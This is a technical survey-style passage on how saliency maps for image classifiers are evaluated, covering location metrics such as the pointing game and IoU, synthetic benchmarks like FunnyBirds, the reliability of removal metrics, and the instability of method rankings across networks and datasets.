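The pointing game, which Zhang and colleagues introduced together with Excitation Backprop, checks only the pixel with the highest value in the map. If that pixel lies inside the annotation, it counts as a hit, and the method's score is the share of images with a hit. The energy-based version divides the sum of the values inside the annotation by the map's total. Intersection over union (IoU) turns the map into a mask by keeping only pixels above a threshold, then divides the area where the mask and annotation overlap by the total area they cover together.

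Suppose an image is a row of eight pixels and the object covers pixels 3 to 5. The masks here keep every pixel with at least half of the map's highest value:

| Map | Values | Pointing game | Energy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 9, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | Hit | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| B | 0, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 0, 0 | Hit | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| C | 0, 6, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 | Miss | 0.67 | 0.75 |

Energy ranks the maps A, B, C, and IoU ranks them in the reverse order. The IoU ranking also depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 70 per cent of the highest value, map B scores a perfect 1 and map C scores 0.

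A box is an easy target. Nishankar and colleagues tested methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with exact outlines, and the boxes around those outlines covered 59 per cent of the image on average. A random pixel is therefore a hit more often than not. On ResNet-50, eight of eleven methods scored at least 0.92. These are some of the results:

| Method | Pointing game, box | Energy, outline |
|---|---|---|
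| Random | 0.61 | 0.18 |
| Plain gradient | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.51 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.58 |

SmoothGrad nearly matches Grad-CAM in the pointing game but barely beats the plain gradient on the energy metric. Even for the best methods, over 40 per cent of the total saliency falls outside the object. Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values before computing energy, so evidence against the class counts the same as evidence for it.

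Coarse maps have a further advantage in the pointing game. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares methods on a vision transformer. One of them, KernelSHAP, hides patches of the image and gives every pixel in a patch the same value, so many pixels tie for the highest value. The test counted a hit if any of the tied pixels fell inside the object's outline, and KernelSHAP scored highest, at 0.96. When the test instead picked one of the tied pixels at random, KernelSHAP fell behind a propagation method that had scored 0.86 under the first rule.

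### Heatmaps against radiologists

In medicine, experts can provide both the reference outlines and a human baseline. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, cite the chest X-ray benchmark of Saporta and colleagues (2022) as evidence of a persistent gap between heatmaps and radiologists. The benchmark's test set has 668 X-rays from 500 patients and covers ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others drew their own outlines and marked the most representative point of each finding, so that radiologists and heatmaps could be scored on the same two metrics, IoU and the pointing game.

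The seven methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and Occlusion. Saporta and colleagues ran Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and integrated gradients on DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4, and the other four only on DenseNet-121. All seven did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, and its detailed comparison with the radiologists looks like this:

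| Grad-CAM compared with radiologists | IoU | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten findings | 24% lower | 29% lower |
| Lung lesions, the largest gap | 76% lower | 66% lower |
| Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly worse | 5 | 7 |
| Findings where Grad-CAM was significantly better | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small, elongated or irregular in shape. It also localized support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, poorly. The classifier detected these devices with an area under the ROC curve of 0.97 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but the highest point of Grad-CAM's heatmap fell on them only 36 per cent of the time, and the heatmap's IoU was 0.16. When a finding occurred in several places, the heatmap often merged them into one large area.

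Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two findings, collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) and lung tissue filled with fluid or other material (consolidation). For consolidation, its IoU was more than double theirs, probably because radiologists differ so much over the borders of such a finding. Even for an enlarged heart, where the radiologists agreed best with the reference, their IoU was only 0.72.

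The comparison between methods is uneven. For IoU, Saporta and colleagues blurred the maps from integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and LRP with windows of 50 to 100 pixels, which they tuned on separate images, but they used the unblurred maps for the pointing game. The pointing game depends on a map's highest pixel, which can easily be an outlier in a speckled map but summarizes a whole region in a Grad-CAM map.

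### What a low score can mean

Saporta and colleagues point out that a low score has three possible explanations: the network used the wrong part of the X-ray and the map shows this correctly, the network used the right part and the map is wrong, or both are at fault. In the first case, the map scores poorly for exposing a shortcut, which is what many people want saliency maps to do. A useless map can also score well, since one that always highlights the centre of the image will often overlap with the object.

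The same ambiguity arises when researchers use location scores to judge networks. *CBM-Bench* (2026) ranks six concept bottleneck models, which first predict named features, such as wing colour, and then derive the class from them. It computes the energy score with three saliency methods, including Guided Grad-CAM and gradient times input. On one dataset of object parts, the ranking from gradient times input correlated negatively with the rankings from the other two methods, which were almost identical to each other (Spearman correlation 0.94). Six models are too few for precise correlations, but a ranking that can reverse with the choice of saliency method isn't a reliable way to compare models.

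Tuning a method for location can also make it less faithful. *Playing the Network Backward* adds adjustable settings to LRP's αβ-rule. On the vision transformer, the settings that located objects best raised the share of the map on the object from 0.51 to 0.71, but they also raised the area under the curve for removing the top 20 per cent of pixels from 6.97 to 7.48, where lower is better. The network and test images were the same, so the tuned maps moved towards the object's outline and away from the pixels whose removal affects the output. Removal scores have their own biases, but the result shows that a gain in location can't be assumed to be a gain in faithfulness.

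### The grid pointing game

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to ask for less. In the grid pointing game, which Böhle and colleagues introduced in 2021, the network processes a grid of photographs from different classes, and the method explains one of those classes. The score is

L = (sum of positive values in the tile of that class) / (sum of positive values in the whole grid).

A uniform map of a 2 by 2 grid scores 0.25. The map may highlight anything in the right photograph, including the background.

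Suppose a network recognizes boats mostly by the water around them, and a perfectly faithful map for "boat" has these positive values:

| Tile | On the object | On the background |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 3 | 5 (water) |
| Espresso | 0 | 0 |
| Clock | 0 | 0 |
| Pelican | 0 | 2 (water) |

On the boat photograph alone, the energy score for the boat's outline would be 3/8, or 0.38, although the map is correct. The grid score is 8/10, or 0.8, because it also counts the water around the boat as correct. The remaining 0.2 falls on the pelican's water, which does raise the logit for "boat". The same method would get a perfect score if the pelican photograph were replaced with one of a violin, with no water in it.

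The grid pointing game assumes that no other tile contains evidence for the class. To make this more likely, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, use only photographs that the network classifies with at least 99 per cent confidence. Even so, they show a grid in which two dogs of different breeds each support the other's class. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, add a version that counts only pixels that provably remain important under small changes to the image.

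### How much of Grad-CAM's lead survives

Grad-CAM usually scores the importance of activations in the last convolutional layer, while gradient methods score the input pixels. Rao and colleagues argue that this makes Grad-CAM's task easier, because it only has to account for the few layers after that point. They compared methods at the input pixels, a middle layer and the last convolutional layer of VGG-11 and ResNet-18, with 2,000 maps per method.

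When computed at the input pixels, integrated gradients and gradient times input put almost as much positive value outside the correct tile as inside it. At the last layer, both located the tile about as well as Grad-CAM, nearly eliminating its lead. Grad-CAM also lost its advantage when computed at the pixels, where its median score on VGG-11 was below that of a uniform map.

This result was inevitable on ResNet-18. As on ResNet-50, gradient times input at the last layer, summed over the feature maps, is the Grad-CAM map before the ReLU. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same map because the logit is a linear function of those feature maps. Only VGG-11, which has non-linear layers after its last convolution, provides independent evidence that the methods perform alike.

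Rao and colleagues blurred the pixel maps from integrated gradients on VGG-11 with a Gaussian window of 257 pixels, more than half the width of the grid. The blurred maps located the right tile better than Grad-CAM's maps did. With a window of 129 pixels, the Spearman correlation between the two methods' scores on individual grids rose from 0.34 to 0.80. The two methods' maps also looked alike.

On ResNet-18, blurring helped integrated gradients but not gradient times input, so it isn't a general remedy. Rao and colleagues suspected batch normalization, which centres a layer's inputs on zero and so scrambles the signs of the contributions. A VGG-11 with batch normalization behaved like ResNet-18, which supports their explanation.

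The longer study by Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, covers seven convolutional networks and adds LRP. An LRP composite that mostly used the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers located the right tile well at every depth, including the pixels. To find out why, they varied γ, which controls how much extra weight positive contributions get. Setting γ to 0 gives the ε-rule, and increasing it brings the rule closer to the positive-only rule. Results at the pixels were poor for γ up to 0.01 and good for larger values.

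Their explanation is that the positive-only rule preserves the signs that relevance has near the output. If the last layers assign positive relevance to the right tile, the relevance passed back from it stays positive in earlier layers. The grid pointing game compares whole regions, so it can't detect the weakness Sixt and colleagues found in composite maps, which is that the details within a region don't depend on the class.

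### Cutting the tiles apart

Rao and colleagues removed the remaining assumption by changing the network as well as the image. In their DiFull test, each tile passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classifier at the end. No other tile can affect that classifier's logit, so any attribution outside its tile must be an error. They also put a second photograph of the explained class in the opposite corner, to detect methods that highlight the class wherever it appears.

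Grad-CAM highlighted both photographs because it gives each feature map a single weight, which applies to both the connected and the disconnected photograph. All the other class-activation methods in the test except LayerCAM had the same problem. The gradient methods scored almost perfectly because the derivative with respect to a disconnected photograph is zero.

Grad-CAM does fail on the altered network, but its averaging loses nothing on a standard ResNet. The result matters for classifiers that treat positions differently, for example by relying on one fixed corner of the image. A perfect score doesn't prove much either, as Rao and colleagues acknowledge. DiFull doesn't check where in the correct tile the values fall, so random numbers multiplied by the gradient would pass.

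### Birds with removable parts

Synthetic images allow checks on smaller regions. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered cartoon-like birds of 50 invented species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail. The renderer can omit any part without leaving a hole. They removed between zero and five random parts from half of the training images, so the network was also trained on incomplete birds. The background contains no information about the species.

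Their correctness score adds up the map's values on each part and compares the ranking of the five sums with the ranking of the drops in the logit when each part is removed. The score is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. Suppose removing the beak, wings, tail, feet and eyes lowers the logit by 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. A map that swaps the beak and wings in the ranking has a ρ of 0.9 and scores 0.95, while a map with no correlation scores 0.5.

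Completeness measures whether the map highlights the parts the network needs and leaves out irrelevant ones. The contrastivity test produces a map for each of two wrong species. Each species shares a different pair of parts with the bird, and its map should give more weight to that pair. Random guessing would again score 0.5.

| Method and network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Mean |
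|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, VGG-16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Gradient times input, VGG-16 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input, ResNet-50 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| LRP variant for transformers, ViT-B/16 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

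Hesse and colleagues ran LRP only on the vision transformer, ViT-B/16. For the two convolutional networks, the gradient times input rows also give the results for LRP's ε-rule with a negligible ε.

Grad-CAM and integrated gradients tie on VGG-16, but integrated gradients is clearly ahead on ResNet-50. Training the networks a second time changed the mean score of integrated gradients by less than 0.01 on either network. Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse maps miss small parts, and ResNet-50's coarser grid may explain why Grad-CAM does so much worse there. All three methods have poor correctness scores on ResNet-50. A score of 0.55 means a correlation of only 0.1 between the importance in the map and the measured effect.

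Taking absolute values of integrated gradients lowered contrastivity from 0.92 to 0.84 on VGG-16 and from 0.98 to 0.86 on ResNet-50. Absolute values had helped in Yang and colleagues' planted-trigger test, where the saliency map only had to locate the trigger. Here, the signs help to show which parts belong to another species.

The objection about shortcuts doesn't apply to FunnyBirds, which compares the map with the parts that affect the output of the network being tested. If the beak had no effect on the output, a map that gave it no importance would score well. But the test removes one part at a time. If the beak and the tail are each enough to identify the species, removing either one changes the output little, and a map that highlights both looks wrong. The images are also much simpler than photographs, so Hesse and colleagues recommend using the dataset alongside benchmarks on natural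 images.

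## Whether the metrics agree with one another

Removal and location metrics often rank the same saliency methods differently, so the metrics need checking too. Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their checks from psychological testing, which is also meant to measure things nobody can observe directly. A test is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A metric has to be reliable to be valid, but reliability doesn't guarantee validity.

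### Images as raters

In this analogy, each image is a rater who ranks the saliency methods by their scores on one metric. The more similar the rankings from different images, the more reliable the metric. Here are some invented AOPC scores under MoRF, where higher is better:

| | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 0.6 (1st) | 0.5 (2nd) | 0.2 (3rd) |
| Image 2 | 0.5 (1st) | 0.1 (3rd) | 0.3 (2nd) |
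| Image 3 | 0.4 (2nd) | 0.6 (1st) | 0.1 (3rd) |
| Image 4 | 0.9 (1st) | 0.4 (2nd) | 0.2 (3rd) |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures this inter-rater reliability as 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and about 0 if the rankings are random. For complete rankings without ties, the disagreement between two ranks is their squared difference. In the table, this averages 0.778 between a method's ranks on different images and 1.455 between any two of the twelve ranks, so alpha is 1 − 0.778/1.455 = 0.47. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable.

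Tomsett and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and scored four methods on all 10,000 test images: the plain gradient (as absolute values), gradient times input, Deep Taylor Decomposition, and DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images. A Sobel edge detector served as a control. The metrics were AOPC in both orders, with up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels removed, and the faithfulness estimate. The latter removes one pixel at a time and correlates the fall in the output with the pixel's value in the map. These are some of the alphas:

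| Metric | Four methods, mean colour | Four methods, random colours | With edge detector, mean colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| MoRF, 20 pixels | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| LeRF, 20 pixels | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The highest value, 0.48, is well below 0.65, and it is that high largely because the edge detector consistently ranked low under MoRF. Alpha therefore depends on which methods a study includes, and adding an obviously bad one can raise it.

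Gevaert and colleagues extended the analysis to 14 methods and eight datasets, with 256 correctly classified images from each. Most metrics had low alphas. They were generally more consistent on MNIST and Fashion MNIST than on the other datasets, and insertion had low consistency on almost every dataset. The most consistent metric was impact coverage, which adds a patch designed to change the network's prediction and measures how well the highest-ranked pixels overlap with it.

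The grid pointing game can be much more reliable. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) tested a version of it and found that alpha on ResNet-50 was 0.88 for grids of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for grids drawn from all of ImageNet. On VGG-11, it stayed below 0.6. They point out that a map marking a single pixel in the right photograph would get a perfect score, so a high alpha doesn't make the metric valid.

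### A stable mean and an uncertain verdict

A method's mean score over a dataset can be precise even if alpha is low. Tomsett and colleagues found that scores varied widely between images, but the confidence intervals around the means were very narrow because they used 10,000 images.

Suppose one method beats another on 154 of 256 images, or 60 per cent. If the methods were equally good, a result at least this lopsided would occur only about once in a thousand times. The first method is therefore almost certainly better on most images of this kind, by this metric. But anyone who used that result to choose between the two maps of a single new image would pick the worse one about 40 per cent of the time. A radiologist can't judge the map of one X-ray from a method's mean score, though that score can help a hospital choose a method.

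Gevaert and colleagues recommend that users run their own comparison on their own data:

1. Choose a control, such as a random map or an edge detector.
2. Try many metrics on a few images, and keep those with a high alpha and low correlations with one another.
3. Use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare each method with the control on the same images.
4. Compare the best methods in pairs, and report the share of images on which each one wins.

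The ImageNet example used 64 images for the second step and dropped every metric with an alpha below 0.3. Grad-CAM then scored better than DeepSHAP on most of the remaining metrics but clearly worse on two. One removes whole segments of the image, and the other counts how many pixels must be removed before the predicted class changes. Such conflicts are likely when one deliberately keeps weakly correlated metrics, so the user still has to decide which metric matters most.

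### Why MoRF and LeRF gave opposite rankings

When Tomsett and colleagues replaced the most relevant pixels first (MoRF), gradient times input scored best with the mean colour as the replacement, and DeepSHAP scored best with random colours. When they replaced the least relevant pixels first (LeRF), the ranking was the same for both replacements but roughly the reverse of the MoRF ranking. The edge detector and Deep Taylor Decomposition scored best, and gradient times input scored worst.

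They suggest two causes. First, edge-like maps give low values to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these areas removes little information, which helps these maps under LeRF. Second, replacing the pixels along an edge with the mean colour only changes the edge's contrast, which hurts these maps under MoRF.

The second cause is how LeRF treats negative values. Gradient times input and DeepSHAP produce signed maps, and LeRF removed the pixels with the most negative values first, rather than those closest to zero. Both methods did worse than a random order. The network was more than 99 per cent confident on 59 per cent of the images, so removing evidence against the class could hardly raise its output. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 80 per cent, both methods beat the random order. Much of the reversal may therefore come from the choice of replacement and the handling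 of signs.

### What a correlation between metrics measures

Vandersmissen and Oramas (2023), in *On the Coherency of Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, compared metrics on ImageNet using eight methods, including Grad-CAM, LRP, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. For each method, they computed the Spearman correlation between its scores on two metrics across images, after aligning the metrics so that a positive correlation means agreement. These are the ranges over the eight methods on ResNet-50:

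| Metrics | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Deletion and ROAD | 0.70 to 0.93 |
| Insertion and deletion | −0.72 to −0.64 |
| Insertion and ROAD | −0.90 to −0.67 |
| Pointing game and any of these three | −0.22 to 0.09 |

They conclude that insertion and deletion reflect opposite ideas of a good explanation. However, a negative correlation can arise even if every map is correct. In the earlier example with contributions of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the correct map has a deletion area of 15 and an insertion area of 25. For a second image whose contributions are half as large, the correct map has areas of 7.5 and 12.5. The first image has the better insertion score and the second has the better deletion score. Images that the network classifies confidently tend to have large areas under both curves, whatever the map.

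Tomsett and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Maps of frogs generally scored better than those of other classes under MoRF and worse under LeRF, as one would expect if the network's output for frogs falls easily. The faithfulness estimate agrees weakly with AOPC under LeRF. Tomsett and colleagues describe the two as slightly anti-correlated, with correlations from −0.22 to −0.09, but a low AOPC is good under LeRF, so a negative correlation indicates agreement.

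High correlations across images can mislead too. Suppose a new replacement colour lowers all of method A's scores by the same amount and leaves method B's unchanged. Each method's old and new scores correlate perfectly, but A may have fallen behind B. On ImageNet, Gevaert and colleagues found correlations of 0.54 to 0.92 between versions of the same metric with different replacements. They concluded that the versions are largely redundant, but it doesn't follow that the versions rank methods the same way.

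Deletion and ROAD do not always agree. Vandersmissen and Oramas suggest that deletion with a blurred replacement can be used instead of the slower ROAD because the two scores correlate strongly. They also write that gradient methods do better on both metrics. Yet in their results, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients have the two worst ROAD scores, at 0.447 and 0.292, where lower is better. Blurring SmoothGrad's maps improved its ROAD score to 0.185 but made its deletion score slightly worse.

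*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert et al., 2023) avoided this problem by averaging each method's scores over 2,000 images before comparing metrics. The study used nine saliency methods and three controls, and measured agreement with Kendall's τ. Without ties, this is the share of pairs that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

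No two of their six faithfulness metrics correlated significantly in all three settings (ResNet-50 and VGG-16 on ImageNet, and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10). When pixels were deleted one by one, the results depended heavily on the value that replaced them. The rank correlation τ between two replacement values was sometimes below 0.2, so about 40 per cent or more of the ranked pairs changed order. Deletion by patches was much more stable, with τ always above 0.85. Poolpol and colleagues add that results can also depend on patch size and on whether one measures confidence in the predicted class or the true one.

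### Different properties or noise

Disagreement between two metrics is harmless if they measure different properties. Gevaert and colleagues suggest that the difference is linked to necessity and sufficiency. Insertion mostly tests whether the highlighted pixels are sufficient for the prediction, and deletion tests whether they are necessary.

If a classifier outputs 10 for "bicycle" when it detects at least one wheel and zero otherwise, insertion and deletion can disagree about two saliency maps. Map P ranks the front wheel first, then the frame, then the rear wheel. Map Q ranks both wheels ahead of the frame. Insertion scores the maps equally, because both rank a wheel first and one wheel is enough to bring the output to 10. Deletion favours Q, because the output falls to zero after two removals instead of three. If the classifier needed both wheels, deletion would give a tie and insertion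 would favour Q.

*AgroVisNet* (2026) reports a disagreement between insertion and deletion on a network that recognizes diseases from photographs of leaves. Two saliency methods, one of them Grad-CAM, beat a random order on insertion, with areas under the curve of 0.932 and 0.925 against 0.902. On deletion, where lower is better, the random order scored 0.225 and the two methods scored 0.356 and 0.340. The paper attributes the deletion result to evidence spread across the whole leaf, much of which remains when a compact region is removed. Deleting pixels in random order also scatters holes across the leaf, which may disrupt its texture everywhere, so part of the random order's lead could come from missing-pixel bias.

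Noise is a more worrying reason for metrics to disagree. If two metrics measure the same property but half of the variance in each is independent noise, their expected correlation is only 0.5. Repeating a measurement reveals this noise. Tomsett and colleagues considered repetition unnecessary because their network and saliency methods were deterministic, but many metrics use random colours or random sets of pixels.

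Gevaert and colleagues computed Sensitivity-n 100 times on each of 256 images. Relative to its mean, the score varied much less between repetitions when they removed random groups of segments instead of random pixels, especially on large images. A hundred random subsets represent the possible combinations of segments far better than they represent the possible combinations of 50,176 pixels.

A metric that correlates with no other may be noisy. *DocXEval* (2026), which evaluates explanations of models that read documents, found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.65 between Sensitivity-n and other faithfulness metrics. Two metrics correlated with none of the others, and they showed no statistically significant differences between the explanation methods. A metric that measures a different property should still show differences between some methods.

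### Control maps

Stassin and colleagues used three control maps that do not depend on the network: random values, a Sobel filter, and a smooth blob in the centre of the image. No faithfulness metric consistently ranked all three poorly. On ResNet-50, both versions of deletion ranked the random map well. One metric, which checks how steadily the output rises as increasingly important pixels are restored, ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on the other.

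The random map's good rank is a clear warning, but the blob's is harder to interpret because many ImageNet photographs have the object in the middle, so the blob may cover pixels that the network uses. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) argues that saliency maps should have to beat the best trivial control instead of a random map. That is sensible, because a method that can't outperform a fixed blob has added nothing that the metric can detect.

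### Maps of known quality

The most direct way to validate a metric is to test it on maps whose correct order is known. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) mixed noise into SmoothGrad-Squared and Grad-CAM maps at six levels, from none to 100 per cent. A valid metric should rank the maps from least to most noisy.

The F-Fidelity paper compares four removal tests: plain removal, ROAR, R-Fidelity and F-Fidelity itself. R-Fidelity removes only a random part of the highlighted pixels, to keep the image closer to a real one. F-Fidelity does the same, but it also fine-tunes a copy of the network on randomly masked images and never removes more of an image than was masked during fine-tuning. Because the fine-tuning doesn't use the saliency maps, the copy can't learn to identify the class from the shape of the removed area.

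The table gives the Spearman correlation between the correct order and each test's ranking under MoRF, with signs changed so that 1 means perfect agreement. The network was a ResNet. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Original map and dataset | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
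| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, plain removal and ROAR ranked Grad-CAM's maps almost backwards, with noisier maps scoring better. A likely reason for plain removal's result is that noise scatters the holes, and scattered holes damage the image more than a compact one. Zheng and colleagues attribute ROAR's result to the class information in the holes and possible problems with retraining. When the least relevant pixels were removed first (LeRF), all four tests ranked the maps correctly in every case, so the failures occur in only one order of removal.

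F-Fidelity clearly did best, but it scores a fine-tuned copy of the network rather than the original. The experiment also compares only different versions of the same map, so a metric that detects added noise in a Grad-CAM map may still not show whether Grad-CAM or integrated gradients is more faithful.

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) used a similar series of increasingly noisy explanations, in this case curves showing each feature's effect. Faithfulness correlation, a close relative of Sensitivity-n, ranked the less noisy explanation higher 98.0 per cent of the time. Two other metrics did so only 32.4 and 34.6 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Max-sensitivity, which measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, reached 95.8 per cent. But the central blob in Stassin and colleagues' experiment gets a perfect max-sensitivity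 score because it never changes. Ranking less noisy explanations higher is therefore not enough to show that a metric measures faithfulness.

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, replaced the neural network with a decision tree, which makes its prediction by testing one pixel after another, so the pixels it tests are known exactly. On synthetic images of simple shapes, the resulting maps scored 0.79 on faithfulness correlation, 0.78 on the faithfulness estimate and 0.22 on a version of AOPC. The researchers expected a score of 1 on all three and concluded that the metrics are unreliable.

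An AOPC of 0.22 may not be a bad score, because the highest possible AOPC depends on how far the output can fall. A tree also compares each pixel with a threshold, so replacing even an important pixel changes nothing if the new value is on the same side of the threshold. The effect of the background is more informative. When textures replaced the black background, faithfulness correlation fell to 0.30 and the faithfulness estimate to 0.49, although the maps still marked exactly the pixels that the tree had tested.

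## How the methods rank across models and datasets

A ranking of saliency methods on one network and dataset often does not hold on another. Few studies can detect this. Of the 15 earlier papers that Duan and colleagues list, none used more than three networks, and only three examined whether rankings were consistent. Duan and colleagues' 2024 benchmark, Meta-Rank, compares eight methods on six convolutional networks and four datasets. Gradient times input ranks first in Meta-Rank but at or near the bottom in a large 2025 comparison.

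### How much the ranking moves

A test case in Meta-Rank combines a network, a dataset and an order of removal. Duan and colleagues used 13 combinations of network and dataset:

| Dataset | Networks |
|---|---|
| NWPU-RESISC45 (remote-sensing images) | ResNet-18, Inception-v4, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B2, DenseNet-121 |
| Food-101 | ResNet-18, Inception-v4, VGG-19 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, Inception-v4, VGG-19 |
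| Places-365 (scenes) | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 |

They tested each combination twice, once removing the most relevant pixels first (MoRF) and once removing the least relevant first (LeRF), for 26 cases in total. In each case they recorded the network's accuracy as they removed pixels and ranked the methods by the area under the accuracy curve.

Three of the networks appear with three of the datasets, so it is possible to change one factor at a time. Duan and colleagues call a Spearman correlation above 0.8 between two rankings strong:

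| What changes | Comparisons | Strong correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Order of removal | 9 | 0 |

The threshold for a strong correlation is not especially strict, because two rankings can meet it and still have different winners. For eight methods, the correlation is 1 − S/84, where S is the sum of the squared rank differences. If the winner drops to fourth place and the three methods below it each move up one, S is 9 + 3 = 12 and the correlation is still 0.86. Even so, 38 of the 45 comparisons fell below the threshold.

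Both strong correlations between networks are between ResNet-18 and Inception-v4 on Food-101. The ranks of individual methods varied widely. Under MoRF on VGG-19, Guided Backpropagation did very well on ImageNet but came third from last on Food-101. LRP came last on Inception-v4 with ImageNet but did much better on the other two networks. Gevaert and colleagues had already warned in 2022 that metric results on one dataset may not hold on others.

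Rankings were much more stable within a single training run. On ResNet-18 with remote-sensing images, the ranking after 200 epochs (passes through the training data) differed by only one change from the rankings after 100 and 150 epochs, under both orders of removal. Measurement noise therefore probably doesn't explain the large differences between networks. But the learning rate shrank throughout training, so the late checkpoints were probably very similar networks. Training the same architecture again from a different random start would be a harder test of stability.

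### What the leaderboard scores mean

To combine the 26 rankings, Duan and colleagues compute the share P of cases in which one method beats another and convert it to log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)). They then look for a score for each method so that the difference between any two scores equals the log-odds for that pair. A difference of g therefore implies that the higher-scoring method wins a share 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ) of cases.

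| Method | Score | Implied share of cases won against the next method |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 2.07 | 73% |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 | 76% |
| Plain gradient | −0.05 | 54% |
| LRP | −0.22 | 51% |
| Guided Backpropagation | −0.26 | 67% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 95% |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 | – |

The gap of 0.25 between the top two methods is too small to show that either is better. A 56 per cent share of wins is about 15 of the 26 cases. If the cases were independent, a method would win at least that many against an equally good rival 28 per cent of the time. Many of the cases share a network or a dataset, which makes the evidence for a difference weaker still.

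Duan and colleagues describe the top three methods as performing positively and the other five negatively. However, the scores add up to zero, so a score's sign shows only whether the method is above or below the average of these eight.

Eight methods form 28 pairs, and eight scores usually can't match 28 log-odds exactly. The standard solution is least squares, which makes each score the sum of a method's log-odds against the other seven, divided by eight. If one method beats another in every case, P is 1 and the log-odds are infinite. Duan and colleagues don't explain how they handle this, but Deconvolution's score of −3.97 suggests that it happened. Losing 25 of 26 cases gives log-odds of −3.22, so a method that won at least one case against every other method could score no lower than 7 × (−3.22)/8 = −2.82.

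If the scores come from a least-squares fit, the infinite log-odds of a perfect record must be replaced with a finite number, and the choice of number also affects other methods' scores. Treating a perfect record as 99 per cent gives log-odds of 4.6, and treating it as 99.9 per cent gives 6.9. Changing from 99 to 99.9 per cent would add 0.29 points to the score of a method that always beats Deconvolution, which is more than the gap between first and second place.

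### Why gradient times input may come first

Duan and colleagues suggest that multiplying by the input makes the maps more stable. Another possible reason is that the metric favors the top three methods, which, unlike the plain gradient, compare a pixel's actual value with a baseline, usually zero. If the benchmark removes pixels by setting them to zero, it measures nearly the same thing as these methods.

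The results with ROAD, which fills removed pixels from their neighbours, fit this explanation. Duan and colleagues repeated four of the cases with ROAD and report that for gradient times input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, among others, accuracy often fell faster when the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first (LeRF) than when the highest-ranked were (MoRF). They treat this as a defect of ROAD, because accuracy should fall faster under MoRF. But the maps could also have ranked the pixels wrongly, or the result could come from how LeRF treats negative values.

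Their other objection to ROAD is that its rankings did not correlate strongly between any of the four cases. But four of the six pairs of cases differ in both network and dataset, and a good metric might rightly rank methods differently in those pairs. Only the other two pairs test the agreement between MoRF and LeRF that ROAD was meant to improve.

Duan and colleagues also hope that a wide range of cases will neutralize the bias from missing pixels. Averaging cancels errors that vary at random from case to case, but not a bias that always favours the same kind of map, and all 26 cases remove pixels in the same way.

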